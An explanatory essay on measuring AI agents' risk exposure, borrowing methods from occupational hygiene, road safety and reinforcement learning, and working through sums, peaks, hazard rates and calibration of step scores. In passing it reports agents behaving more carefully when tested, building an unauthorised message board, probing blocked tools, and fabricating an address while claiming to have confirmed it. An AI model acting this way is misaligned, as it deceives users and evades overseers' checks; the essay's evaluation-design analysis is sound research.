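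OSHA requires employers to act before a worker reaches the full dose. At 50% of that dose, an eight-hour average of 85 dBA, the employer has to offer hearing protectors and test the worker's hearing every year. If the worker's hearing threshold has worsened by an average of 10 dB across three test frequencies, the employer normally has to follow up, for instance by refitting the protectors. The dose therefore determines who gets tested, and the tests can reveal harm that the dose limit did not prevent. OSHA separately limits the peak of any sudden noise, such as a hammer blow, to 140 dB.

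### Which days and which workers to measure

All these calculations start from measurements, and exposure can vary greatly from day to day. *Testing Compliance with Occupational Exposure Limits for Airborne Substances* (2022), guidance by the British and Dutch hygiene societies, gives the example of 26 measurements from a cotton mill's weaving sheds. Most are low, but one or two are several times the usual value. Workplace measurements typically have this skewed shape, and hygienists call them lognormal because their logarithms usually follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

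To see how much the number of measurements matters, BOHS supposed a limit of 1.7 mg/m³, fitted a lognormal curve to all 26 results, and then did the same with seven of them chosen at random:

| | 26 measurements | 7 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated mean (mg/m³) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 0.52 to 0.79 | 0.40 to 1.77 |
| Estimated 95th percentile | 1.38 | 1.77 |
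| 95% upper bound on the 95th percentile | 1.98 | 6.9 |

Seven measurements gave almost the same mean as 26 but very little information about the worst days. Based on the seven, the level that 5% of exposures exceed could be just above the limit or four times as high. A developer who runs an agent seven times and averages its exposure score could likewise get a good estimate of a typical run but learn very little about the bad ones. Agents' scores may not be lognormal, which would have to be checked against real logs.

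Hygienists can't measure every worker's exposure every day, so they group workers with similar exposure and measure some members of each group. BOHS says that job titles are almost certainly not enough to define a group, because exposure depends on the materials, the processes and the way each person works. Grouping AI agents by their underlying model would probably fail for the same reason, because two agents running the same model can have different tools, permissions and tasks.

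For each group, BOHS recommends starting with three measurements of randomly chosen workers. If all three are below a tenth of the limit, the hygienist can stop for the time being. If any exceeds the limit, the group fails. Otherwise, the hygienist collects at least nine measurements in total and calculates

U = (log of the limit − mean of the logged measurements) ÷ standard deviation of the logged measurements

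With nine measurements, U must be at least 2.035 to pass. This gives 70% confidence that fewer than 5% of the group's exposures are above the limit. If the distribution were known exactly, a U of 1.645 would be enough. The extra margin allows for the small sample.

High variability, as well as high exposure, can make a group fail the test. Suppose the limit is 1.7 mg/m³ and the geometric mean (the typical value for lognormal data) is 0.5 mg/m³. If the geometric standard deviation (a measure of how widely the results spread) is 1.8, U is 2.08 and the group passes. If it is 2.0, U is 1.77 and the group fails, even though its typical exposure is the same.

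Even a group that passes may include someone who is regularly overexposed. Two people doing the same job can have different exposures because of small differences in their equipment or habits, and BOHS says that employers may not offset one worker's low exposure against another's high exposure. The hygienist therefore runs a second test if differences between workers account for at least 20% of the total variance. The group passes this test only if there is a less than 20% probability that any individual in it has more than 5% of their exposures above the limit.

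A cheaper approach is to begin with the worker likely to have the highest exposure, as NIOSH's *Occupational Exposure Sampling Strategy Manual* (Leidel, Busch and Lynch, 1977) tells employers to do. OSHA likewise advises its inspectors to use quick screening to help assess the employees with the greatest potential for exposure. If the chosen worker's exposure is very low, the rest are probably safe too. However, the method depends on choosing the right person, and it doesn't estimate how exposure varies across the group.

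One day's exposure under the limit is weak evidence that other days are under it too. Leidel and colleagues cite earlier NIOSH work on the chance that at least 5% of a worker's unmeasured days are over the limit when the one measured day was under it. That work was the basis for an action level at half the limit, above which the employer has to keep measuring. BOHS adds that a limit nobody may ever exceed discourages measurement. An employer with two results under the limit has a reason to stop, because a third might show a violation.

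The eCampusOntario chapter warns that workers may behave differently while someone is sampling the air, so that the results don't represent a normal day. The same concern applies to agents that act more carefully when they appear to be under test. But a developer has an advantage over a hygienist, and can calculate exposure from the logs of every real run, not just a sample.

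## Exposure scores for agent trajectories

To calculate exposure from a log, a developer needs a score for each step and a rule for combining the scores. Researchers who train robots or study road accidents have worked on this problem, and their solutions closely resemble a hygienist's dose.

### Costs that add up

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the constrained version, each step also has a cost c, such as 1 for every step a robot spends too close to a person. The program has to maximise its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit d:

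E[c₁ + c₂ + ... + c_T] ≤ d

The accumulated cost is like a dose, and its limit, d, is like an exposure limit. Because the cost has its own limit, the program can't make up for danger by working faster. According to Lyu and colleagues, test suites such as Safety Gym made it common to report accumulated cost alongside task performance.

However, the limit applies to an average over many runs. If d is 25, a robot that incurs a cost of 25 in every run meets the limit, and so does one that incurs no cost in nine runs out of ten and 250 in the tenth. The mathematics works for any value of d, so it provides no basis for choosing one.

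Road safety researchers start from time-to-collision, which is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and heading. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of two seconds. Minderhoud and Bovy (2001), in *Extended time-to-collision measures for road traffic safety assessment*, extended this from a single point on the road to a vehicle's whole trajectory along a stretch of it. They proposed two measures, both of which need a threshold τ below which the situation counts as dangerous:

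Time-exposed time-to-collision (TET) = total time for which TTC ≤ τ

Time-integrated time-to-collision (TIT) = ∫ (τ − TTC) dt, over the time for which TTC ≤ τ

TET measures only duration, while TIT also takes account of how far below the threshold the driver went. Suppose the threshold is three seconds:

| | Time below the threshold | TTC during that time | TET | TIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 4 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 4 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
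| Driver B | 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 1 | 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 |

Driver A has the higher TET, but driver B has the higher TIT. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, consider TIT more accurate. They also point out that both constructions work for any measure that has a threshold, so they aren't limited to cars. But TIT, like noise limits, has a built-in exchange rate. It gives a time-to-collision that is two seconds below the threshold for one second the same weight as one that is one second below it for two seconds.

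Minderhoud and Bovy designed the measures to compare situations such as traffic with and without a driver-support system. In their own comparison, the measures rated some designs of intelligent cruise control as more dangerous than no system at all. *Ozone* (2026), which describes a software platform for transport research, lists TET and TIT among the field's widely used measures.

### Do close calls predict crashes?

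A comparison like the one between cruise-control designs is useful only if a higher score means more danger. Road researchers can check this because they have large records of harm, which most people who test AI agents lack.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking detected through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking is much more common than crashing, and in one month of data it appeared on 18 times as many road segments as had crash records. In both states, segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after adjustment for road type, number of lanes and the presence of a ramp.

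The strength of the relationship differed greatly between the two states, however. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural, a doubling of hard braking was associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Li and colleagues suggest that traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the gap. Crash estimates based on Virginia's braking data would be wrong in California, and an exposure score calibrated on one company's agents might have the same problem at another company.

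Other evidence points to a real but loose connection. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) used a two-dimensional version of time-to-collision to count risky moments during lane changes, and compared the counts with recorded crashes on the same road segments. The highest correlation, between sideswipe risks and sideswipe crashes, was 0.514, so the counts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that such measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. It notes that many encounters with a time-to-collision under 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers don't agree on which threshold indicates danger.

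One reason is that the scores depend on the assumptions behind them. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) criticizes measures based on vehicle motion for this, since researchers derive them from simple rules of movement rather than observed collisions. Time-to-collision works well when one car follows another. Westhofen and colleagues explain that at a junction the simplest version is often infinite, because two cars on crossing paths are rarely on course to reach exactly the same point at the same instant. TET and TIT would then both be zero, even if the cars narrowly missed each other.

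Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, tried to avoid fixed rules. They trained a neural network on ordinary driving to learn how much space road users leave each other in given conditions. The risk score is then

M = log₁₀[ln 0.5 ÷ ln P]

where P is the probability that the space in those conditions would be larger than the space observed. If 999 out of 1,000 comparable encounters leave more room, P is 0.999 and M is about 2.8. If the space is just the median, M is zero. The network saw no crash labels in training, but the researchers tested it on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. A basic version achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, and gave a median of 2.6 seconds in which to prevent the collision. It also did better than the existing measures they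 compared it with.

This design could suit AI agents, because developers have many logs of normal work and few of serious harm. They could learn what normal runs look like from the logs of normal work and keep the logs of harm for testing. But Jiao and colleagues tested a score for a single moment, and the other studies tested counts of events. None of them shows that accumulated time near a collision, the closest parallel to a dose, predicts crashes.

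### An exposure score for robots

ForesightSafety-VLA, the robot benchmark with warning zones described earlier, uses both constructions from road safety. Lyu and colleagues track a safety margin q for each of five kinds of hazard. For heat, q is the distance to the hot region minus the smallest safe distance. For force, q is the allowed contact force minus the measured force. The other three margins cover the distance to obstacles and table edges, the distance between the robot's two arms, and whether the robot has done things in the required order.

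Each margin has a hard threshold at zero and a soft threshold ε above it. The robot is safe when q is at least ε, in the warning region when q is between zero and ε, and in violation when q is below zero. The cost of hazard k at a given step is

c_k = g_k(max(0, ε_k − q_k))

where g is a function that never decreases, so going deeper into the warning region never costs less. The benchmark then calculates two totals for the run:

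Cumulative cost (CC) = the sum of w_k × c_k over all steps and all hazards

Risk exposure time (RET) = the number of steps at which at least one q_k is below ε_k

Suppose a robot must stay at least 10 cm from a hot pan, and ε is 5 cm. Over three steps, its arm is 18 cm, 12 cm and 8 cm from the pan, so the margins are 8, 2 and −2 cm. The first step is safe, the second is in the warning region and the third is a violation. If the weight is 1 and g leaves its input unchanged, the costs are 0, 3 and 7. The cumulative cost is 10 and the risk exposure time is 2. If the arm were also too close to the table edge at the third step, the cost would rise but the exposure time would still be 2.

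Lyu and colleagues built 66 simulated scenarios by making ordinary tabletop tasks more hazardous. They added dangers such as heated cookware, tightened limits such as the minimum gap to a fragile object, or required one action before another. They ran each model 50 times for every combination of task and setting, and sorted the runs into four classes according to whether the robot completed the task and whether it committed any violation:

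| | OpenVLA-oft | RDT | DP | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 42% | 30% | 24% | 20% |
| Unsafe success | 6% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Safe failure | 37% | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| Unsafe failure | 15% | 26% | 32% | 37% |
| Normalised cost | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Adjusted success rate | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The four classes give more information than a success rate. One in eight of OpenVLA-oft's successes involved a violation, compared with three in eight of ACT's. Caution doesn't explain the weaker models' failures, since over half of ACT's were unsafe. Heat was the hardest hazard for both models (normalised cost 0.26 for OpenVLA-oft and 0.54 for ACT), and the order of actions was the easiest.

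In tests of five models on ten of the scenarios, the researchers also made the scenes, instructions and camera images progressively harder. Changes to the scene worsened results the most, while ordinary rewording of the instructions had little effect. When they degraded the images, measured cost rose before the rate of safe success had fully collapsed, so a score based on success would have shown the problem later.

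In one run, a robot lifted a pot successfully but crossed a boundary on the way. It spent about 60% of the run in the warning or violation region for boundaries, 40% in the warning region for heat and 5% in the warning region for force. It was in at least one of these regions for 62% of the run. A count of violations would include the boundary crossing but not the long period near the heat, which never became a violation.

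Lyu and colleagues present this run as evidence that exposure time is useful, but they don't test whether a higher exposure time or cumulative cost predicts harm. The share of runs with a violation is 21%, 36%, 42% and 49% for the four models, which is the same order as their cumulative costs. This is to be expected, because both figures are calculated from the same margins. Whenever q falls below zero it is also below ε, so a violation normally adds to the cost. A violation also means only that the robot crossed a threshold the designers chose, whether or not anything burned or broke.

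With 50 runs per combination, the researchers could do a fairer test by calculating cost from the runs without a violation, then checking whether the scenarios with the highest costs also had the most violations in a separate set of runs. Using real damage as the outcome would be better still. The benchmark already monitors spills and contact with protected objects, but it counts these as extra hazards within the same scoring system, so a test would have to exclude them from the cost.

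### A score for each action

A robot's distance from a hot pan is a physical quantity, but an agent that fills in forms or sends emails has no obvious equivalent. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, rely on judgement instead. Before an agent acts, a language model scores the proposed action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility, and a person can correct the scores. The framework combines them into a weighted average:

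γ = 100 × (u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + ... + uₙsₙ) ÷ (u₁ + u₂ + ... + uₙ)

Each u is the weight of a dimension, and each s is the action's score on it, averaged over the contexts that apply. In the sample thresholds, an action scoring below 30 goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 needs some safeguard, and one above 60 goes to a human. The paper's only case is an illustrative web agent about to submit a sign-up form on an untrusted site. The action scores 58, so the agent must first confirm the email address and verify the user.

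An average over dimensions can hide one serious problem, just as an average over a shift can hide a peak. Suppose an action scores 1 on privacy and 0.1 on nine other equally weighted dimensions. The average is 19 out of 100, so the action goes ahead automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how concentrated the risk is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and this action would get 54. They recommend reviewing outliers when the average is low but the concentration is high, but their sample thresholds use only the average.

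AURA also has no formula for adding up risk across successive actions. If an agent submits thirty forms that each score 29, all thirty go ahead. The framework stores past actions, but mainly to save time and money, so an action that exactly matches an earlier one receives the earlier score. The thirtieth form therefore scores no higher than the first, even if the agent has by then given the same person's details to thirty sites. Satta Chiris and Mishra don't compare their scores with any record of harm.

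### Sum, average and peak

A developer could still add up scores like AURA's over a run. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, of which 180 have a risk score of 0.1, 15 have a score of 1 and 5 have a score of 8. The sum is 18 + 15 + 40 = 73, the average is 0.365 and the peak is 8. The five riskiest steps account for 55% of the sum.

Now suppose the agent also takes 200 idle steps that score zero, such as checking whether a download has finished. And suppose a second agent takes 730 steps that all score 0.1:

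| Run | Sum | Average | Peak | Steps scoring 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 73 | 0.365 | 8 | 20 |
| The same run with 200 idle steps | 73 | 0.1825 | 8 | 20 |
| 730 steps at 0.1 | 73 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The idle steps halve the average without removing any risk. They don't affect the sum, but the sum is the same for the agent that took five very risky steps and the one that took 730 mild ones. Dividing by a fixed 200 steps, as in a time-weighted average, wouldn't separate them either, because all three runs would average 0.365. A developer would need to report at least the sum and the peak, much as hygienists combine a time-weighted average with a ceiling.

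The adjusted success rate in ForesightSafety-VLA has this weakness. It gives each safe success a credit of exp(−λ × CC/T), where CC is the cumulative cost, T is the length of the run, and λ is 1 in the experiments. If the 200-step run were a safe success with a cumulative cost of 73, its credit would be exp(−0.365), or 0.69. Adding 200 idle steps would raise the credit to 0.83. The costs in the benchmark's results tables are also normalised, so a slow robot could look safer than a quick one that spent just as long near the pan. Lyu and colleagues treat the adjusted rate as a secondary summary, and the raw cumulative cost and exposure time don't have this problem.

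An idle step should score zero only if the agent has no access to anything hazardous. An agent that holds write access to a live database while it waits for a download is still exposed, and the measure introduced earlier, which counts unneeded permissions, would add one unit for each step it waits.

Adding the scores also assumes that they are quantities, like parts per million. In the example, one step at 8 counts as much as eighty steps at 0.1. If the judge used 8 only as a label for "very risky", somebody else might have written 4 or 16, and the sum would then be 53 or 113. A run of 900 steps at 0.1, with a sum of 90, would look riskier than the 200-step run if the top score were 4 or 8, but safer if it were 16. Using the peak doesn't require weighing many small risks against a large one, so it is less sensitive to the choice of scale.

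### Steps, tokens, minutes or effects

The examples so far have counted steps, which, unlike hours, have no fixed size. An agent can turn ten steps into one by putting ten commands into a single script. Two developers may also count the same work differently if one logs each tool call as a step and the other logs each turn of a conversation.

Tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, are harder to merge. They are a sensible unit if the agent is the one exposed, because everything it reads enters its context and can influence what it does later. They are a poor measure of contact with the outside world, since an agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning without taking any action. Minutes work well for hazards that other people can exploit. If an agent accidentally makes a private folder public, the danger grows with the time the folder stays open, even if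 the agent does nothing more. But faster hardware can halve the time an agent takes to delete the same files without reducing the damage.

The most direct unit for harm that an agent's own actions cause to other people is an action with an outside effect, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. An agent can't lower this count by waiting, or by combining its commands if the log records each effect separately. The count misses permissions that the agent holds but doesn't use, so it can't replace a measure of access. Hygienists count hours because a worker breathes in more vapour with each hour, but no single unit will track exposure to every hazard an agent creates. The unit should therefore depend on who is exposed and how the harm would reach them.

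*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes evidence relevant to using tokens as a unit of exposure. In one OpenAI evaluation, agents built an unauthorised message board. Participation was about 0% at the three lowest of seven reasoning-effort settings and rose to about 7% at the highest. A separate study found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs at either low or maximal effort, but its software blocked the forbidden tools, and agents probed the rules more often at maximal effort. These results suggest that more reasoning can come with more attempts to exceed what is allowed. They don't show that tokens are the right unit, because an agent set to a higher effort may also take more steps and work for longer.

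Researchers are far from agreeing on a unit. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agent safety published between January 2025 and September 2026, as groundwork for a model in which completing a task, stopping safely and exceeding permitted limits are competing outcomes of each attempt. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time. The budget, which is the number of attempts an agent may make, was unusable as a measure of exposure in 53 evaluations because they counted only whole runs or tasks or did not state a budget in their own unit. It was usable in 30 evaluations and was only a fixed condition in the other 19.

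These counts are approximate. A second coder reviewed a sample of 30 evaluations and agreed with the first on the attempt unit only half the time. Bouke attributes much of this disagreement to papers that use turns, tool calls and runs interchangeably. A third check settled the answers for 50 of the evaluations, but the other 52 had only one coder.

The audit also found that 79 evaluations did not separate running out of budget from failing at the task, and the figure could be as high as 90 if unclear cases are included. This matters because the two kinds of run involve very different amounts of exposure. Suppose two benchmarks each run an agent 100 times with a limit of 50 steps, and in both of them 10 runs end in harm at step 10:

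| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that end in harm at step 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Runs that fail at step 5 | 80 | 10 |
| Runs that reach the 50-step limit | 10 | 80 |
| Total steps | 1,000 | 4,150 |
| Harmful events per 1,000 steps | 10 | 2.4 |

If the benchmarks count all remaining runs as failures, both will report 10% harm and 90% failure, even though the agent in benchmark A did harm four times as often per step. Readers cannot calculate this difference from the published percentages, and only 26 of the 102 evaluations released any of the step-by-step records needed to do so.

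### Finding the risky steps

Even with an agreed unit, somebody has to score the steps. The robot simulator measures distances directly, and a log can show which permissions were active. But a person or a model has to read the run to tell whether an agent should have checked an account number before making a payment, and a long run can contain hundreds of steps.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models do this. The benchmark contains 596 agent trajectories, which average 24 steps each, and 978 steps in total are marked as risky. The risks come from the agent's own mistakes, not from an attacker. In one example, a lookup of a hotel's address fails, and the agent makes up an address and says it has confirmed it. The researchers made most of the risky trajectories by inserting one to three faults into safe ones, and kept only those that all three human reviewers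 accepted.

The models had to decide whether a trajectory was unsafe, find the risky steps and name the type of fault. An answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the marked one, which is generous when the average trajectory has only 24 steps. The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 100:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Human evaluators |
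|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the trajectory is unsafe | 80 | 91 |
| Find the risky steps | 59 | 90 |
| Find them and name one of 5 fault types | 46 | 82 |
| Find them and name one of 12 fault types | 36 | 73 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the first task in the main comparison, and no model in any configuration scored above 38 on the last task. More reasoning didn't reliably improve scores. The human evaluators had trained alongside the people who marked the steps, so other people might do worse. The newest models in the comparison date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

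Claude found about 59% of the risky steps when it had to choose from the five broad fault types. A judge with that success rate would typically miss two of the five worst steps in the 200-step run above. Scoring those two steps 0.1 each instead of 8 would reduce the sum from 73 to about 57. False alarms elsewhere could push the sum back up, so it might be roughly right even though the step scores are wrong. Placing a risk two steps too early need not change the sum, because the order of the steps doesn't affect it, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know which action to block. HINTBench only tests whether a judge can identify risky steps. An exposure score also requires the judge to rate how risky each step is, which is probably harder.

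Stopping an agent before it exceeds a limit would require scoring it while it is still working. To approximate this, Wang and colleagues cut each unsafe trajectory off just after its first risky action and mixed these with partial runs from safe trajectories. The best model had an average F1 score of 64 at telling the two apart, compared with 80 for the best model on complete trajectories. The general-purpose models were much more likely to label a partial run safe, so a running total based on their labels would tend to be too low.

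## The case for adding up hazard rates instead of scores

Some people favour hazard rates because a total exposure score, such as 73, doesn't measure how likely a run was to cause harm. They want each step's number to be a probability, so that they can convert the total into the chance of harm.

Using hazard rates would also settle how much one step counts relative to another. A step with a hazard rate of 0.008 would count as much as eighty steps with a rate of 0.0001. This weighting is a claim about how often things go wrong, so evidence can confirm or refute it.

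### From hazard rates to a probability

Let h₁ be the hazard rate at step 1, h₂ the rate at step 2, and so on. An agent gets through step 1 without harm with probability 1 − h₁. If it does, it gets through step 2 with probability 1 − h₂, so it gets through both with probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂). Continuing to the end of a run of T steps gives

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)...(1 − h_T) = 1 − Π(1 − h_t)

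Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

Λ = Σ −ln(1 − h_t), and P(harm) = 1 − e^(−Λ)

Λ is exactly additive, so the value for a whole run is the sum of the values for its parts. When a hazard rate is small, −ln(1 − h) is almost equal to h (a rate of 0.001 gives 0.0010005). The cumulative hazard, which is the plain sum of the rates, is then very close to Λ. But neither of them is a probability. With a hazard rate of 0.001 at every step, 1,000 steps give a plain sum of 1.0, while the probability of harm is only 0.63:

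| Steps at a hazard rate of 0.001 | Sum of the rates | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 86.5% |

With the logarithmic form, an agent also can't lower its total just by merging steps. Suppose an agent runs ten commands, each with a hazard rate of 0.01, so that Λ is 10 × 0.01005 = 0.1005. If it puts all ten into one script, that single step has a hazard rate of 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.0956, and −ln(1 − 0.0956) is again 0.1005. If merging changes the real risk, for instance because the agent no longer sees each result before it runs the next command, the total should change too.

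Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the constant-rate version of this formula, 1 − (1 − h)^T, from the way banks calculate the probability that a borrower defaults. T is the number of consequential tool calls in an episode. They say that doubling T raises the probability of harm "super-linearly at small h", meaning that it more than doubles. This is wrong, because if the probability is P before T doubles, it is 2P − P² afterwards, which is always less than 2P. In the table, going from 100 to 200 steps raises it from 9.5% to 18.1%. The relationship is nearly linear when the probability is small, but risk can grow faster than length only if the hazard rate rises. Nagaraj and Lee's broader point, that an agent takes on more risk the longer it works without review, doesn't depend on the error.

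### When steps depend on each other

The formula multiplies probabilities, which normally requires independent events. It works for an agent's steps, which are not independent, because each hazard rate is conditional on the earlier steps having been harmless. It gives the wrong answer if we use each step's overall probability of harm instead.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show the difference with a coin toss. Their example concerns whether an agent completes a task, but it works equally well for harm. Suppose one toss decides whether each of two steps is harmful, so that each has an overall probability of 0.5:

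| | Heads makes both steps harmful | Heads makes step 1 harmful, tails makes step 2 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm | 0.5 | 1 |
| Formula with overall probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Hazard rates at steps 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Formula with hazard rates | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected number of harmful events | 1 | 1 |

The last row illustrates a fact that holds however the steps depend on each other. Let p_t be the overall probability that step t causes a harmful event, and let X_t be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The number of harmful events in the run is N = X₁ + X₂ + ... + X_T. Expected values add whether or not the variables are independent, so

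E[N] = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + ... + E[X_T] = p₁ + p₂ + ... + p_T

The same sum is also an upper bound on the probability of at least one harmful event. N is zero in a run without harm and at least 1 in a run with it, so the average of N can't be smaller than the share of runs with harm:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = Σ p_t

If no step in a 200-step run has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, the run has at most a 0.2% chance, regardless of how the steps affect one another. This bound is uninformative once the probabilities for the individual steps add up to 1 or more.

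The cumulative hazard is also an upper bound on the probability of at least one harmful event, because the probability that the first such event comes at step t can't exceed h_t. But it doesn't give the expected number of events. In the coin example, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 in one case and 1.5 in the other, while the expected number is 1 in both. A developer who worries about emails sent to the wrong person, each of which does separate damage, needs the sum of the overall probabilities. If the worry is that an agent will delete a company's only database, the probability that this happens at all matters more, and calculating it requires hazard rates.

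Both totals treat every harmful event alike. To account for severity, a developer can keep a separate total for each kind of harm or add up the expected loss at each step. Nagaraj and Lee instead multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far it reaches. They warn against multiplying the averages of these factors, because an attacker may make all of them worse at once. In their simulation, which uses illustrative numbers, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

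### Less noise than counting

Suppose 90% of an agent's runs are routine, with a 0.01% chance of harm, and the other 10% involve a live database, with a 0.91% chance. The average chance of harm is 0.1%. A tester who counts harmful runs in a sample of 1,000 will see one on average, and the standard error of the estimate is about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the chance being estimated. A tester who knows each run's probability can average those instead. The only remaining noise comes from how many of the 1,000 runs involve the database, and the standard error falls to about 0.009 percentage points. Counting harmful runs would take a sample of about 137,000 to reach the same precision.

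The gain comes from removing the effect of luck. Two runs can take the same risk and end differently, and that difference changes a count of outcomes even though it carries no information about the risk.

*Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on hospital records. The researchers trained a model to generate possible futures for a patient, one medical event at a time. The usual way to predict an outcome such as a dangerously high sodium level is to generate 100 futures and count how many contain it. They instead used the probability, p, that the model gave the outcome at each step. One of their methods adds these probabilities until the outcome occurs or the record ends. The other prevents the model from generating the outcome and calculates 1 − Π(1 − p).

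They proved that both methods are correct on average, and that the product method is never noisier than counting. The sum has no such guarantee, because it can exceed 1 when an outcome is likely. Across 11 outcomes, the two methods typically needed 2.5 to 3.4 times less generated text to match the accuracy of counting over 100 futures, and over 80 times less for the rarest outcomes. The methods saved no text when predicting admission to intensive care in one of the two hospital datasets, because earlier entries in the record usually signal such an admission and leave little random variation to remove.

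*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary text when estimating how often GPT-2, an early language model, produces particular phrases. For half of the phrases compared, it reports the same precision as counting with at most 1.3% of the computation. The improvement was largest for the rarest phrases. A simpler version of the method gave almost no improvement.

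In both studies the researchers were asking what the model would write next, so they could read the probabilities they needed directly from the model. Nobody can do this for most of the harm agents cause. For example, whether a deletion command destroys something valuable depends on what is in the folder and whether a backup exists, and the model's probability of writing the command doesn't account for either.

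### The burden on calibration

Someone therefore has to estimate the hazard rates, and the estimates have to be calibrated, meaning that about one in 1,000 steps rated 0.001 leads to harm. More runs will reduce random noise but won't correct a systematic error. If the true rate is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0001, a run of 1,000 steps appears to have a 9.5% chance of harm when the real chance is 63%.

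The sum of the overall probabilities requires weaker calibration than the product does. In the coin example, a judge who rates both steps at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated at each step, and the sum correctly gives one expected event, but the product gives the wrong probability of harm. The product is right only if the judge is calibrated among runs that have been harmless so far and takes account of what happened in them.

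Testers can estimate hazard rates from logs. For each step, they divide the number of runs whose first event came at that step by the number that reached it with no earlier event. If 500 runs reach step 12 without an event and 5 of them have their first event there, the rate is 0.01. A run that hits the step limit without an event still counts in the denominator for every step it took. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this approach to agents that could claim a reward early or wait for up to 20 steps. It also fits a regression in which the estimated rate can vary with the step, the model and the experimental condition.

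Early claims are common enough to count, but serious harm usually isn't, and splitting runs into steps doesn't create extra evidence. By the rule of three, 200 clean runs give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the harm rate per run. If each run has 150 steps, those runs contain 30,000 clean steps, which give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 per step if the hazard rate is constant. Over a 150-step run, that adds up to the same 1.5%. A better estimate has to use other information, such as how often a type of command has gone wrong elsewhere.

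Attempts to calibrate risk scores for agents are at an early stage. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a scorer that uses nine features of an agent's plan, such as its length and whether any step is irreversible. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, reduced the scorer's calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. But the benchmark had only 428 synthetic instances, and the test used about 60 of them, which is too few to check whether a rating of 1 in 10,000 is accurate. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) avoids the need to calibrate step scores by combining the raw scores into one score for the run and setting the cut-off for acceptance from audited runs. This is sensible when nobody has calibrated the step scores, but the combined score isn't a probability of harm.

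Agents' own judgement is a doubtful source of hazard rates. Lin and colleagues analysed runs of up to 50 steps by four models and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, where an error would matter most for long tasks. Rates may also become inaccurate over time because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, attackers adapt.

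For very rare outputs, even checking an estimate is hard. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rules designed to compare estimates for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which simple sampling can't measure with a reasonable amount of compute.

### Runs that end in other ways

The formula for P(harm) takes the number of steps as given. To predict the risk of a future run, we also need to know how likely the agent is to finish or give up before it does any harm. Bouke uses a competing-risks model for this, in which each attempt can end the run in one of three ways:

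- The agent completes the task within its permissions (probability s).
- It stops safely, by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a person (probability g).
- It produces an effect outside what its operator allowed (probability e).

Otherwise the run continues until the agent has used its budget of K attempts. Each probability is conditional on the run still being in progress.

Bouke splits the probability of an out-of-scope effect into two factors:

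e = a × b

Here a is the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope, and b is the probability that such an attempt takes effect. Estimating them separately helps when harm is rare. Suppose a is 0.02 and b is 0.005, so their product e is 0.0001. A log of 50,000 attempted actions would contain only about five out-of-scope effects, too few for a good estimate of e, but about 1,000 out-of-scope attempts, enough to estimate a to within a few percent. The operator could estimate b by testing the block 10,000 times, which would produce about 50 failures.

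The product is exact only if both factors describe the same conditions, but the operator's test attempts may differ from an agent's. Bouke also warns that the split doesn't cleanly separate the agent from its environment. Permissions and earlier blocks influence what the agent tries, which in turn affects whether the attempt works.

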